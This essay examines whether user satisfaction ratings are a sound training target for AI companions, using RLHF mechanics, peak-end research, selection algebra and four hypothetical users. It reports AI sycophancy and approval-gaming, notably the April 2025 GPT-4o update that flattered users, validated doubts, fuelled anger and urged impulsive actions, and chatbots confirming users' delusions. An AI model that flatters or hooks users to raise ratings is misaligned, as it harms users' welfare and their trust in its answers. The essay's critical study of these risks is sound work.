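# When user-reported satisfaction is the wrong target for AI systems

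## The question and the argument to be tested

Companies that build conversational AI train their models and choose between versions partly on the basis of user satisfaction, as reported through thumbs-up buttons, star ratings and surveys. This is one way to try to make an AI system *aligned*, in the basic sense of acting in accordance with the goals or interests of the people it serves. When someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, a high rating is usually a fair sign that the system did its job, and anyone who doubts it can test the formula. Leisure use has no such test, and some people come to use a thing they enjoy compulsively, repeatedly failing to limit their use and continuing despite harm to themselves. Would a system that got the highest possible ratings from those people count as aligned with them? The answer depends on how reported satisfaction relates to enjoyment, and how enjoyment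 relates to *welfare*, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

### Four users

Suppose a person talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. At the end of each session, the app prompts the person to rate it, and they give it 9 out of 10. People living at least four different kinds of life could give those same ratings.

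- User (a) talks for three hours a night, and the rest of life is intact: work, sleep and friendships are in good order.
- User (b) talks for the same three hours, but work and sleep suffer. This person has tried several times to stop and has failed each time.
- User (c) has the same damage to work and sleep as user (b), and no wish to stop.
- User (d) gives high scores at the time and, a year later, regrets the evenings.

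While the ratings are coming in, all four send the company the same data, an unbroken run of nines.

The case is invented, but its elements come from published research. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a popular companion platform, and surveyed them again about twelve months later. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 331 were still using the platform. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and described one group of users who consulted it compulsively and kept returning after saying that they meant to act on their own. The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show how any of those people fared over a year.

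Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, distinguished between such cases in an August 2025 post that timkellogg.me (2025) reproduces. He was content with heavy reliance on ChatGPT if people are moving towards their own goals and their life satisfaction rises over the years, so user (a) is fine by that standard. He considered it bad if a user "wants to use ChatGPT less and feels like they cannot", as is the case for user (b). He also considered it bad if people think they feel better after talking while the product nudges them, without their knowing it, away from their longer-term well-being, which could describe user (d). User (c) is harder to place because Altman let users define well-being for themselves, and user (c) may well consider the evenings worth the lost sleep.

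### How a rating reaches the model

A user's rating affects an AI system only when a company uses it in training or in deciding what to release. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a second model to them, then train the first model to get higher scores from the second. Companies with consumer products also run a trial on live users.

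Some apps ask users to rate replies with stars or a thumbs up or down, while others show two replies side by side and ask which is better. Developers can also turn star ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated of several replies to the same prompt with a lower-rated one. Most users ignore requests for ratings. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, reported that users rated about 1% of messages, which still came to about 700,000 star ratings a day. The user in the invented case, who gives a rating every night, is therefore far more diligent than most real users, which makes the case favorable to defenders of ratings.

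The developer then fits a *preference model*, a model that predicts which of two replies people will prefer. Most rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every reply *i* a score *r<sub>i</sub>*. Then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability that a person prefers reply *i* to reply *j* depends only on how far the score of *i* exceeds the score of *j*. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Nobody observes the scores directly, so training adjusts the model to score the replies people chose above those they rejected, by margins that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

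The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and the scale has no zero. This matters a good deal for user (b). A preference model fitted this way can rank two replies given at one in the morning, but it can't represent the judgement that both were worse than going to bed, because the comparison didn't include that option. As Lambert notes, the chosen reply need only beat the alternatives shown. A score for a whole session comes closer to capturing that judgement, though a person who rates an evening 9 out of 10 usually isn't comparing it with having gone to bed.

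When the feedback is a single tap, developers can skip the comparison and train a classifier to predict the tap. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart reaction, which users left on roughly one message in a thousand. They called the heart a practical proxy for satisfaction, not a direct measure of it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes several replies to a prompt, the preference model or classifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model and combine several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added the heart reward at a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. With the larger weight, the rate of heart reactions among real users was 28% higher than for a version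 trained without the heart reward. The gains were greatest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. This is evidence that training on approval produces more approval, especially in the kinds of use that the four users represent.

The last method is the A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Good results on such tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. A company can also use people's reactions without retraining the language model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues,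 2023) describes a system at Chai Research that generated several candidate replies and discarded those that a model of users' behaviour scored poorly. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and user retention rose by over 30%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real match to the invented case, a Meta project that produced fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and the team fitted Bradley-Terry models to the comparisons and used reinforcement learning to raise the resulting scores. Users' own thumbs-up played a smaller part. A model that predicted them helped to select training examples, but the team judged it too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Seven-day A/B tests then measured how regularly people used the characters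 and how much. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch improved on the previous version on both measures, with gains of as much as 19.4% in amount of use.

In such a test, when user (b) resolves on Monday to stop but returns on Tuesday, that return counts as much as one that user (a) looked forward to all day. The test also misses user (d)'s regret, which comes some fifty weeks after the test ends. The Meta team openly stated that its goal was engagement, but it also treated a user's continuing within ten minutes as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content". That inference is least reliable for people who are trying to stop.

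All these quantities are *proxies*, measurable things that a developer optimises in place of the thing that matters. They form a chain in which the preference model's score stands in for people's reports, the reports for enjoyment, and enjoyment, perhaps, for welfare. Any one of these links can fail on its own. The twelfth version of Meta's model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the preference model fitted to user traffic, an unusually strong result, but the amount of real use fell by 2.9%. The score no longer tracked the behaviour it was supposed to predict, and the team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

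Few developers, if any, maximise only user ratings. Sharma and colleagues point out that current training also uses written specifications of how a model should behave. The ratings-only case is still worth examining because much commercial reasoning relies on it.

### The argument

The case for treating satisfaction as the target has four premises.

1. A system is aligned with its user if it reliably gives the user what is good for them.
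2. In leisure use, what is good for users is what they enjoy.
3. Users' reports track their enjoyment.
4. The tracking survives optimisation: it still holds after training has pushed the reports as high as they will go.

So a system that maximises users' reports is aligned with them, however much they use it.

The final clause follows because no premise concerns the amount of use. If three hours a night give a user more enjoyment than one, the extra two hours count in the system's favour under this argument.

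The argument is stronger than it may look. Premise 1 is a modest definition that concerns only the user and leaves aside the system's effects on everyone else. Premise 2 would be absurd for medical advice, where the pleasant answer may be wrong, but it is hard to say what entertainment is for if not enjoyment. Anyone who rejects the premise for entertainment has to explain to a contented adult why their contentment is not good enough. Premise 3 requires only that people's ratings roughly correspond to their enjoyment. Engineers distrust Premise 4 most, because a correlation observed when nobody was trying to raise ratings may fail once a powerful optimiser is used to raise them.

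OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It tells users that "Our goals are aligned with yours", because people whom the product really helps will want more of it and keep subscribing. The company counts daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness. But it qualifies the argument in the same post, where it rejects time spent as a measure of success and promises to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

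The four users test different premises. User (d) casts doubt on premise 3, since the session ratings and the report a year later disagree and we have to decide which one tracks the enjoyment. (If the evenings really were enjoyable and the regret is about something else, the case counts against premise 2 instead.) User (b) could count against either premise. The evenings may be a pleasure and still do harm, which would count against premise 2, or the nines may express *wanting*, the pull to start or continue an activity, which can grow while the pleasure shrinks, and that would count against premise 3. User (c) bears most directly on premise 2. This person doesn't complain, so a critic has to appeal to some standard of a good life other than the person's present attitude. User (a) shows why critics can't condemn a system for long hours alone, since this user also spends long hours with it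 and nothing in their life has gone wrong.

Unlike the earlier premises, Premise 4 concerns what happens to a whole population's ratings and enjoyment as the system changes, so no single user's history can refute it. Testing it requires comparing the two before and after training.

Compulsive use is the hard case because the usual fix does not work on it. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's praise for a bad business plan does so under a false impression and would withdraw it on learning the facts, so a developer can hope to fix the problem with better-informed raters. User (b) already knows about the lost sleep and the trouble at work, has tried to stop, and may still be giving an honest and accurate 9, so there may be no error in the data to correct. If the features that make a session enjoyable also make it hard to leave, further training on the ratings could turn some people like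 user (a) into people like user (b) without lowering any scores.

Evidence on AI companions is still limited. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier research relied largely on one-off surveys, short experiments and retrospective accounts, and their own year-long study retained only 439 of its 1,182 participants. Video games have been studied for much longer. People play them for pleasure, sometimes for very long hours and sometimes to their detriment. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder as a diagnosis, and researchers have debated in detail where enthusiasm becomes disorder and how to measure the harm. Those debates concern the same distinctions that separate user (a) from user (b) and user (b) from user (c). The comparison is imperfect because a companion converses, remembers what its user has confided and may have been trained on the reactions of similar people.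 Findings about why players cannot stop may therefore not apply to chatbots, even where the methods for distinguishing keen players from compulsive ones do.

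## What a satisfaction report measures

According to premise 3, users' reports track their enjoyment. The best argument for relying on reports is that the main alternative, inferring what people like from what they do, goes wrong in a predictable way. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. The host is relying on what economists call *revealed preference*, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Platforms make the same assumption when they treat long sessions as a sign of happy users.

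### When longer use means less value

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the chips into a model of scrolling. After each item, such as a post or a video, an impulsive system in the user reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise a reflective system decides, taking into account how long the impulsive system is likely to keep the user there. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the authors treat its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

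- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system. The authors call this *moreishness*.

At first the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective system has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W* and brings nothing. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net value, *S*, are therefore

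$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Set *W* at 1 and *v* at 1.5, and vary the other two:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
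| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these changes each lengthen the session from 10 items to 14. One raises the user's net value from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps adding moreishness, sessions keep getting longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions leave the user with a net value of exactly zero, even though the platform in their model wants its users to be happy.

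Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content may also be better. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 to a maximum of 1.9. The user then does best with moderately moreish content (*p* = 0.5), which gives sessions that last 11 items and have a net value of 6. The longest sessions run to nearly 19 items, but their net value is back to zero.

The model fits a person who stays too long on a given evening. It fits user (b) less well, because in the model the reflective system decides whether to open the app, whereas user (b) decides to stay away and opens it anyway. The paper notes that moreishness lacks some properties of addiction, such as the way past consumption changes the value of later consumption. But the model still gives a reason to ask people, because it requires users to have an accurate idea of what a visit is worth to them, which the platform doesn't know.

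### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far users' behaviour and stated wishes diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

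Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Yet users preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, a weaker preference than we would expect if time spent revealed what they wanted. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). Most of these differences are small, and only the political tweets provide evidence that engagement and stated wishes conflict.

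The researchers then built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had judged. It contained less anger and sadness and more happiness than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan, though mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues caution that the engagement algorithm had picked about half of this small pool, and that a platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

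Some behaviour shows what people value nearly as well as a direct statement does. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X professed with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), while the values the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their professed values, but their replies hardly did, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. The data on likes and replies came from only 149 people, so the contrast is tentative, but it suggests that deliberate approval, such as a thumbs-up for a chatbot, is closer to a survey answer than to time spent.

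### Four things a nine may express

So there is good reason to ask people. But premise 3 is about enjoyment, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to be shown. When the companion app asks "How was your chat?" and the user gives it 9 out of 10, the score may reflect the user's pleasure at that moment or their memory of the whole session. It may also reflect their opinion of the product ("this is a good app") or even of their life ("I'm happier since I started doing this"). The same user could rate some of these highly and others poorly.

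Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, supply terms for the first two. *Instant utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant a moment is, as the person reports it at that moment. *Remembered utility* is the person's later evaluation of the whole episode. Both differ from what the authors call *total utility*, the amount of pleasure the episode really contained. If *u*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure, an episode that lasts until time *T* has a total utility of

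$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

The integral follows from a few conditions, including that adding neutral time changes nothing and that making any moment better never makes the whole worse. By this measure, three equally pleasant hours contain three times as much pleasure as one.

When people rate an experience from memory, its best and final moments can matter much more than its length. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes a study in which 32 people watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips, some about 45 seconds long and others about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to record how they felt throughout, then rated each film overall. For the pleasant films, the average of the best and final moments had a correlation of 0.77 with the overall rating, a pattern psychologists call the *peak-end rule*. Once the researchers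 had accounted for that average, the film's length had a correlation of only 0.06 with the rating, which psychologists call *duration neglect*.

The same bias can affect choices. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90. The first 60 seconds were the same both times, and the water warmed by one degree during the extra 30 seconds. When offered a choice of which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

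If the rating of an evening with a companion followed the peak-end rule, a few good minutes could determine it. The evening might begin with ten minutes at 9 on a ten-point scale of pleasure, continue for two hours and forty minutes at 4, and end with a warm ten-minute goodbye at 9. The average over the evening would be about 4.6, but the rating would be 9 because the best moment and the last were both 9.

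It is uncertain how far the peak-end rule applies to such an evening. The early experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasure with displeasure. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people in which adding a less desirable gift to a very desirable one did not lower satisfaction, although the rule predicts that it would. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with happy and violent scenes, and their average rating across the scenes predicted their overall evaluation better than the peak and the end did. However, they rated the scenes after the film, so memory had already affected the ratings that were meant to be momentary. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*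 (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) does find a peak-end effect. In 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people over about four weeks of ordinary life, peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how happy people later thought they had been, though the influence varied with the wording of the question.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found that the peak-end average had a correlation of 0.58 with later evaluations, but the plain average of the whole episode did about equally well. The length of the episode had almost no effect. Duration neglect is therefore better supported than the peak-end rule, and it weakens the argument that satisfaction is the right target. That argument credits the system with the enjoyment in the second and third hours, but a session rating barely reflects those hours. At best, the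 rating shows how good the time was on average. To estimate total enjoyment, a developer would have to multiply the rating by the number of hours, which brings back the problems of measuring time spent.

User (d)'s nines at the time and regret a year later seem to contradict each other. Strijbosch and colleagues cite a study of holidays in which peaks and ends predicted people's evaluations after three weeks but not after seven. According to a review of such findings in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, people who look back over longer intervals rely less on details of the episode and more on general knowledge about it. User (d)'s regret is therefore poor evidence that the evenings were dull, though it may be strong evidence that this person now thinks the year was badly spent, which bears on premise 2.

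People's satisfaction with a product can change without a measurable change in their general well-being. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with the experience of staff from seven large platforms. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in their general well-being. Even large changes to a feed typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. These results don't prove that feeds are harmless, because an average can hide a large effect on a small group, and compulsive users may well be such a group.

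### Who answers, and what they are asked

So far the user has answered every night, which few real users do. The low response rate matters mainly because those who answer aren't a random sample. People choose when to tap a button, and they complain far less readily than they approve. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

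A small difference in users' willingness to answer can badly distort satisfaction ratings. Suppose that 600 sessions out of 1,000 were good and 400 were poor, and that users rate 4% of the good ones and 1% of the poor ones. The company receives 24 good ratings and 4 poor ones, and concludes that 86% of sessions went well when the true figure is 60%. Platforms can reduce the problem by surveying randomly chosen users, though those users can still ignore the survey. An in-app prompt also never reaches people who have left. If user (b) manages to stay away for two weeks and is glad of it, the company receives no rating for that time.

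Most users don't answer satisfaction surveys, so companies train models to predict what they would have said. YouTube does this for all its users. When a company optimises predicted satisfaction, much of its target is therefore a guess about people who never answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the predictions of such models typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

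Satisfaction ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. The staff also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, because a question like whether a post was worth your time sets such a low bar. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". When nearly everyone gives high ratings, user (b)'s 9 may mean only that nothing went wrong.

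Companies can choose a survey question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company adopted its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to justify demoting bad content, but a company that wanted to justify long sessions could look for a suitable wording in the same way.

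### What the session displaced

Even a user who answers every time, remembers perfectly, and is asked a well-worded question rates only what happened in the session. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, an item is worth *v* − *W* to the user, where *v* is the item's own value and *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise have done. A user asked to rate a chat reports something like *v*. To report the difference, they would have to imagine what they would have done instead and how much they would have valued it, and few people do that when answering a pop-up.

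The omission matters even if pleasure is all that counts. Suppose user (b) gets 9 points of pleasure an hour from chatting and would have got 6 an hour from an evening without it. Over three hours, the app adds 9 points. If the lost sleep then lowers each of the next 14 waking hours from 7 points to 6, user (b) loses 14 points and ends up 5 worse off, despite truthfully rating the chat 9. The loss comes the next day, when no one is asking about the chat, and user (b) may blame it on work.

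Kahneman and colleagues saw part of this problem. They point out that the pleasure of an afternoon walk depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis, and they propose adding up moments of experience over the whole period so that the total includes such effects. This works only if the period is long enough to contain them. The theory also requires episodes that are independent of the rest of a person's life, and *Back to Kahneman*, a later critique, argues that these may be hard to find. A nightly habit that cuts into sleep is clearly not independent in this way.

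User (c) has the same losses but no wish to stop. Kahneman and colleagues suspect, but don't test, that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction: they remember the intense pleasures and give little weight to the long stretches of mild misery in between. If this were true of user (c), even a carefully considered verdict on the whole year could overstate how much pleasure the year contained.

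### What reports are good evidence of

Reports work best when users are asked a narrow question about something they have just experienced. Platform staff had seen this in practice, and one told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works": a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers and see the improvement in what teenagers report, but it will struggle to raise their general well-being. Users also notice things that no automatic measure detects. For example, whether a message counts as harassment can depend on who sent it and the history between the two people.

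For a companion app, then, a session rating is reasonable evidence of how pleasant the user remembers the session being. If the company asks a random sample of users and enough of them reply, it can also use ratings to learn which of two versions people more enjoy talking to. Premise 3 holds only as a claim about how pleasant the sessions were on average for those who answered. Ratings are much weaker evidence of how much pleasure a user had over a whole night, and almost no evidence of whether the user would have been happier asleep.

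Better questions would capture some of what a satisfaction rating omits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. The answers are still self-reports, with the same problems of memory and non-response. But if users (a) and (b) both rate a night's chat 9, (a) could answer no to "Did you stay longer than you meant to?" while (b) answers yes. User (c), who meant to stay until three in the morning, would also answer no.

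## What happens when AI is trained on approval

Even if ratings track enjoyment fairly well for the replies a chatbot gives today, training on the ratings will change the replies, and the new ones may score well for different reasons. Premise 4 is the claim that this doesn't happen, or doesn't matter much. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many targets keep working tolerably well, so the law is too strong as a general rule, but a little algebra shows when a target fails.

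### Choosing the best-rated reply

The simplest way to optimise for ratings is to generate several replies and send the one with the highest score, as Chai Research did. Write the rating *R* of a reply as

$$R = V + A$$

where *V* is the reply's value to the user and *A* is appeal that adds nothing to that value, such as empty flattery or a hook that makes it awkward to say goodnight. In premise 4, *V* is enjoyment. A critic who cares about welfare can read it as welfare, and the algebra stays the same.

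Suppose that *V* and *A* both follow bell curves across the replies a model might give (strictly, that they are jointly normal). The best-rated of *n* replies will then lie, on average, *m<sub>n</sub>* standard deviations above the mean rating, where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 replies it is about 1.77. Each extra point of rating comes with Cov(*V*, *R*)/Var(*R*) extra points of value, on average. The covariance in that fraction is positive if value and rating tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Multiplying the two gives the average change in value:

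$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta V] = m_n\,\mathrm{SD}(R)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = m_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,R)}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}$$

Set the standard deviation of *V* at 1 and choose the best of 16 replies:

| SD of appeal | Correlation of value and appeal | Change in rating | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.50 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +3.95 | +0.79 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +3.06 | 0 |
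| 2 | −0.7 | +2.62 | −0.48 |

In the first row, value and appeal are independent and vary equally. The variance of *R* is 2 and its covariance with *V* is 1, so value rises by 1.77 × 1/1.41, or 1.25, which is half the rise in ratings. In the last row, appeal varies twice as much as value and tends to be lower when value is higher. The covariance of *V* and *A* is −1.4, so the covariance of *V* and *R* is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The variance of *R* is 1 + 4 − 2.8 = 2.2, so its standard deviation is 1.48. Ratings rise by 2.62 and value falls by 0.48. A developer who saw only the ratings would think the last row slightly better than the first.

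Value falls when its covariance with the rating is negative, which means when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,A) < -\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

A reversal requires the correlation between value and appeal to be lower than −SD(*V*)/SD(*A*). No correlation can be lower than −1, so a reversal is possible only if appeal varies more than value does. This demanding condition should somewhat reassure defenders of ratings. Flattery that is equally common in good and bad replies wastes part of the optimisation without reversing it. To show that ratings make things worse, a critic has to show that more appealing replies tend to be less valuable. Whether a reversal occurs may also differ between users. A message that invites another hour of conversation may be a treat for a user whose life is in good order, but bad for one who has been trying to get to bed.

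The model leaves out several things. Its bell curves imply that more selection always moves value further in the same direction, but in practice a system can improve at first and then get worse as selection reaches strange replies at the extremes. It also assumes that the developer sees the true rating, but a preference model makes its own mistakes, and heavy selection will favor replies that the preference model overrates. Finally, it treats users' tastes as fixed, although months of conversation with an AI companion might change them.

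### When agreeing scores higher than correcting

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of the argument that doesn't require bell curves and holds for any distribution. Let *U* be the share of possible replies that score no higher than a given one. Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* replies changes the frequency of any feature by *n* times the covariance of that feature with *U*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With 16 replies, *U*<sup>15</sup> is about 0.21 for a reply at the 90th percentile and 0.86 for one at the 99th. The change therefore depends mainly on which replies are common at the very top, and a type of reply with a poor average score can still spread if a few examples score extremely well. Reinforcement learning behaves similarly. When training is light, a feature becomes more common if it covaries positively with the reward.

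Shapira and colleagues study *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They show that training amplifies it most when the model is about as likely to agree with the user as to correct them. A model that corrects the user 99% of the time produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

The paper traces the problem to the people who compare replies. In the Bradley-Terry model, whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons. A mild preference for agreement may therefore do no damage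 if raters also strongly reject it in the worst cases.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user over replies that correct them. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Using the same reward model to choose the best of more and more replies made the system more sycophantic and less truthful on those prompts, but had the opposite effect on the rest.

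User ratings may be especially prone to this bias, because the person who clicks a thumbs-up button also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest in this situation, since someone with a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that shares it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already rewarded correctness, safety and compliance with its written specification, among other things. It later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

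Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told the New York Times, in a report that Khaleej Times carried as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the winning candidate was called HH internally. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

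Members of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, had talked to HH themselves and thought it felt off. The Decoder reported that the team found the model too sycophantic. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy to settle the question, and it went with users' positive signals.

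The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that evening it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

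In this real case, good ratings accompanied a worse product, but it is a poor experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that the thumbs data likely contributed. It is also weak evidence about systems trained on approval alone, because approval was one reward among several. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the other rewards had been discouraging replies that were appealing but empty, and the trouble started when their influence shrank. It is also unclear why users approved of the model in the test but complained so loudly after the launch. They may have liked the praise at first and tired of it after many replies, or the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave the ratings.

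### What Claude users approved of

Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude conversations turned up the compulsive users mentioned earlier, looked at approval on a much larger scale. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would push the user in one of those directions:

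- Reality distortion potential, for example when the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential, for example when the user lets the AI decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, for example when the user sends a partner messages that the AI has written word for word.

The potential for harm does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but usually uses that control well.

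Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, which came from one week in December 2025, as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed the study's lead author at the time, estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

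The study also graded how heavily users relied on the AI. Severe reliance, meaning the user seemed unable to function without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In one cluster of these, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limit. The researchers estimate that in about a quarter of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from other people. Most users had some support, with gaps that the AI filled, and a few had plenty. Loneliness therefore only partly explains heavy reliance.

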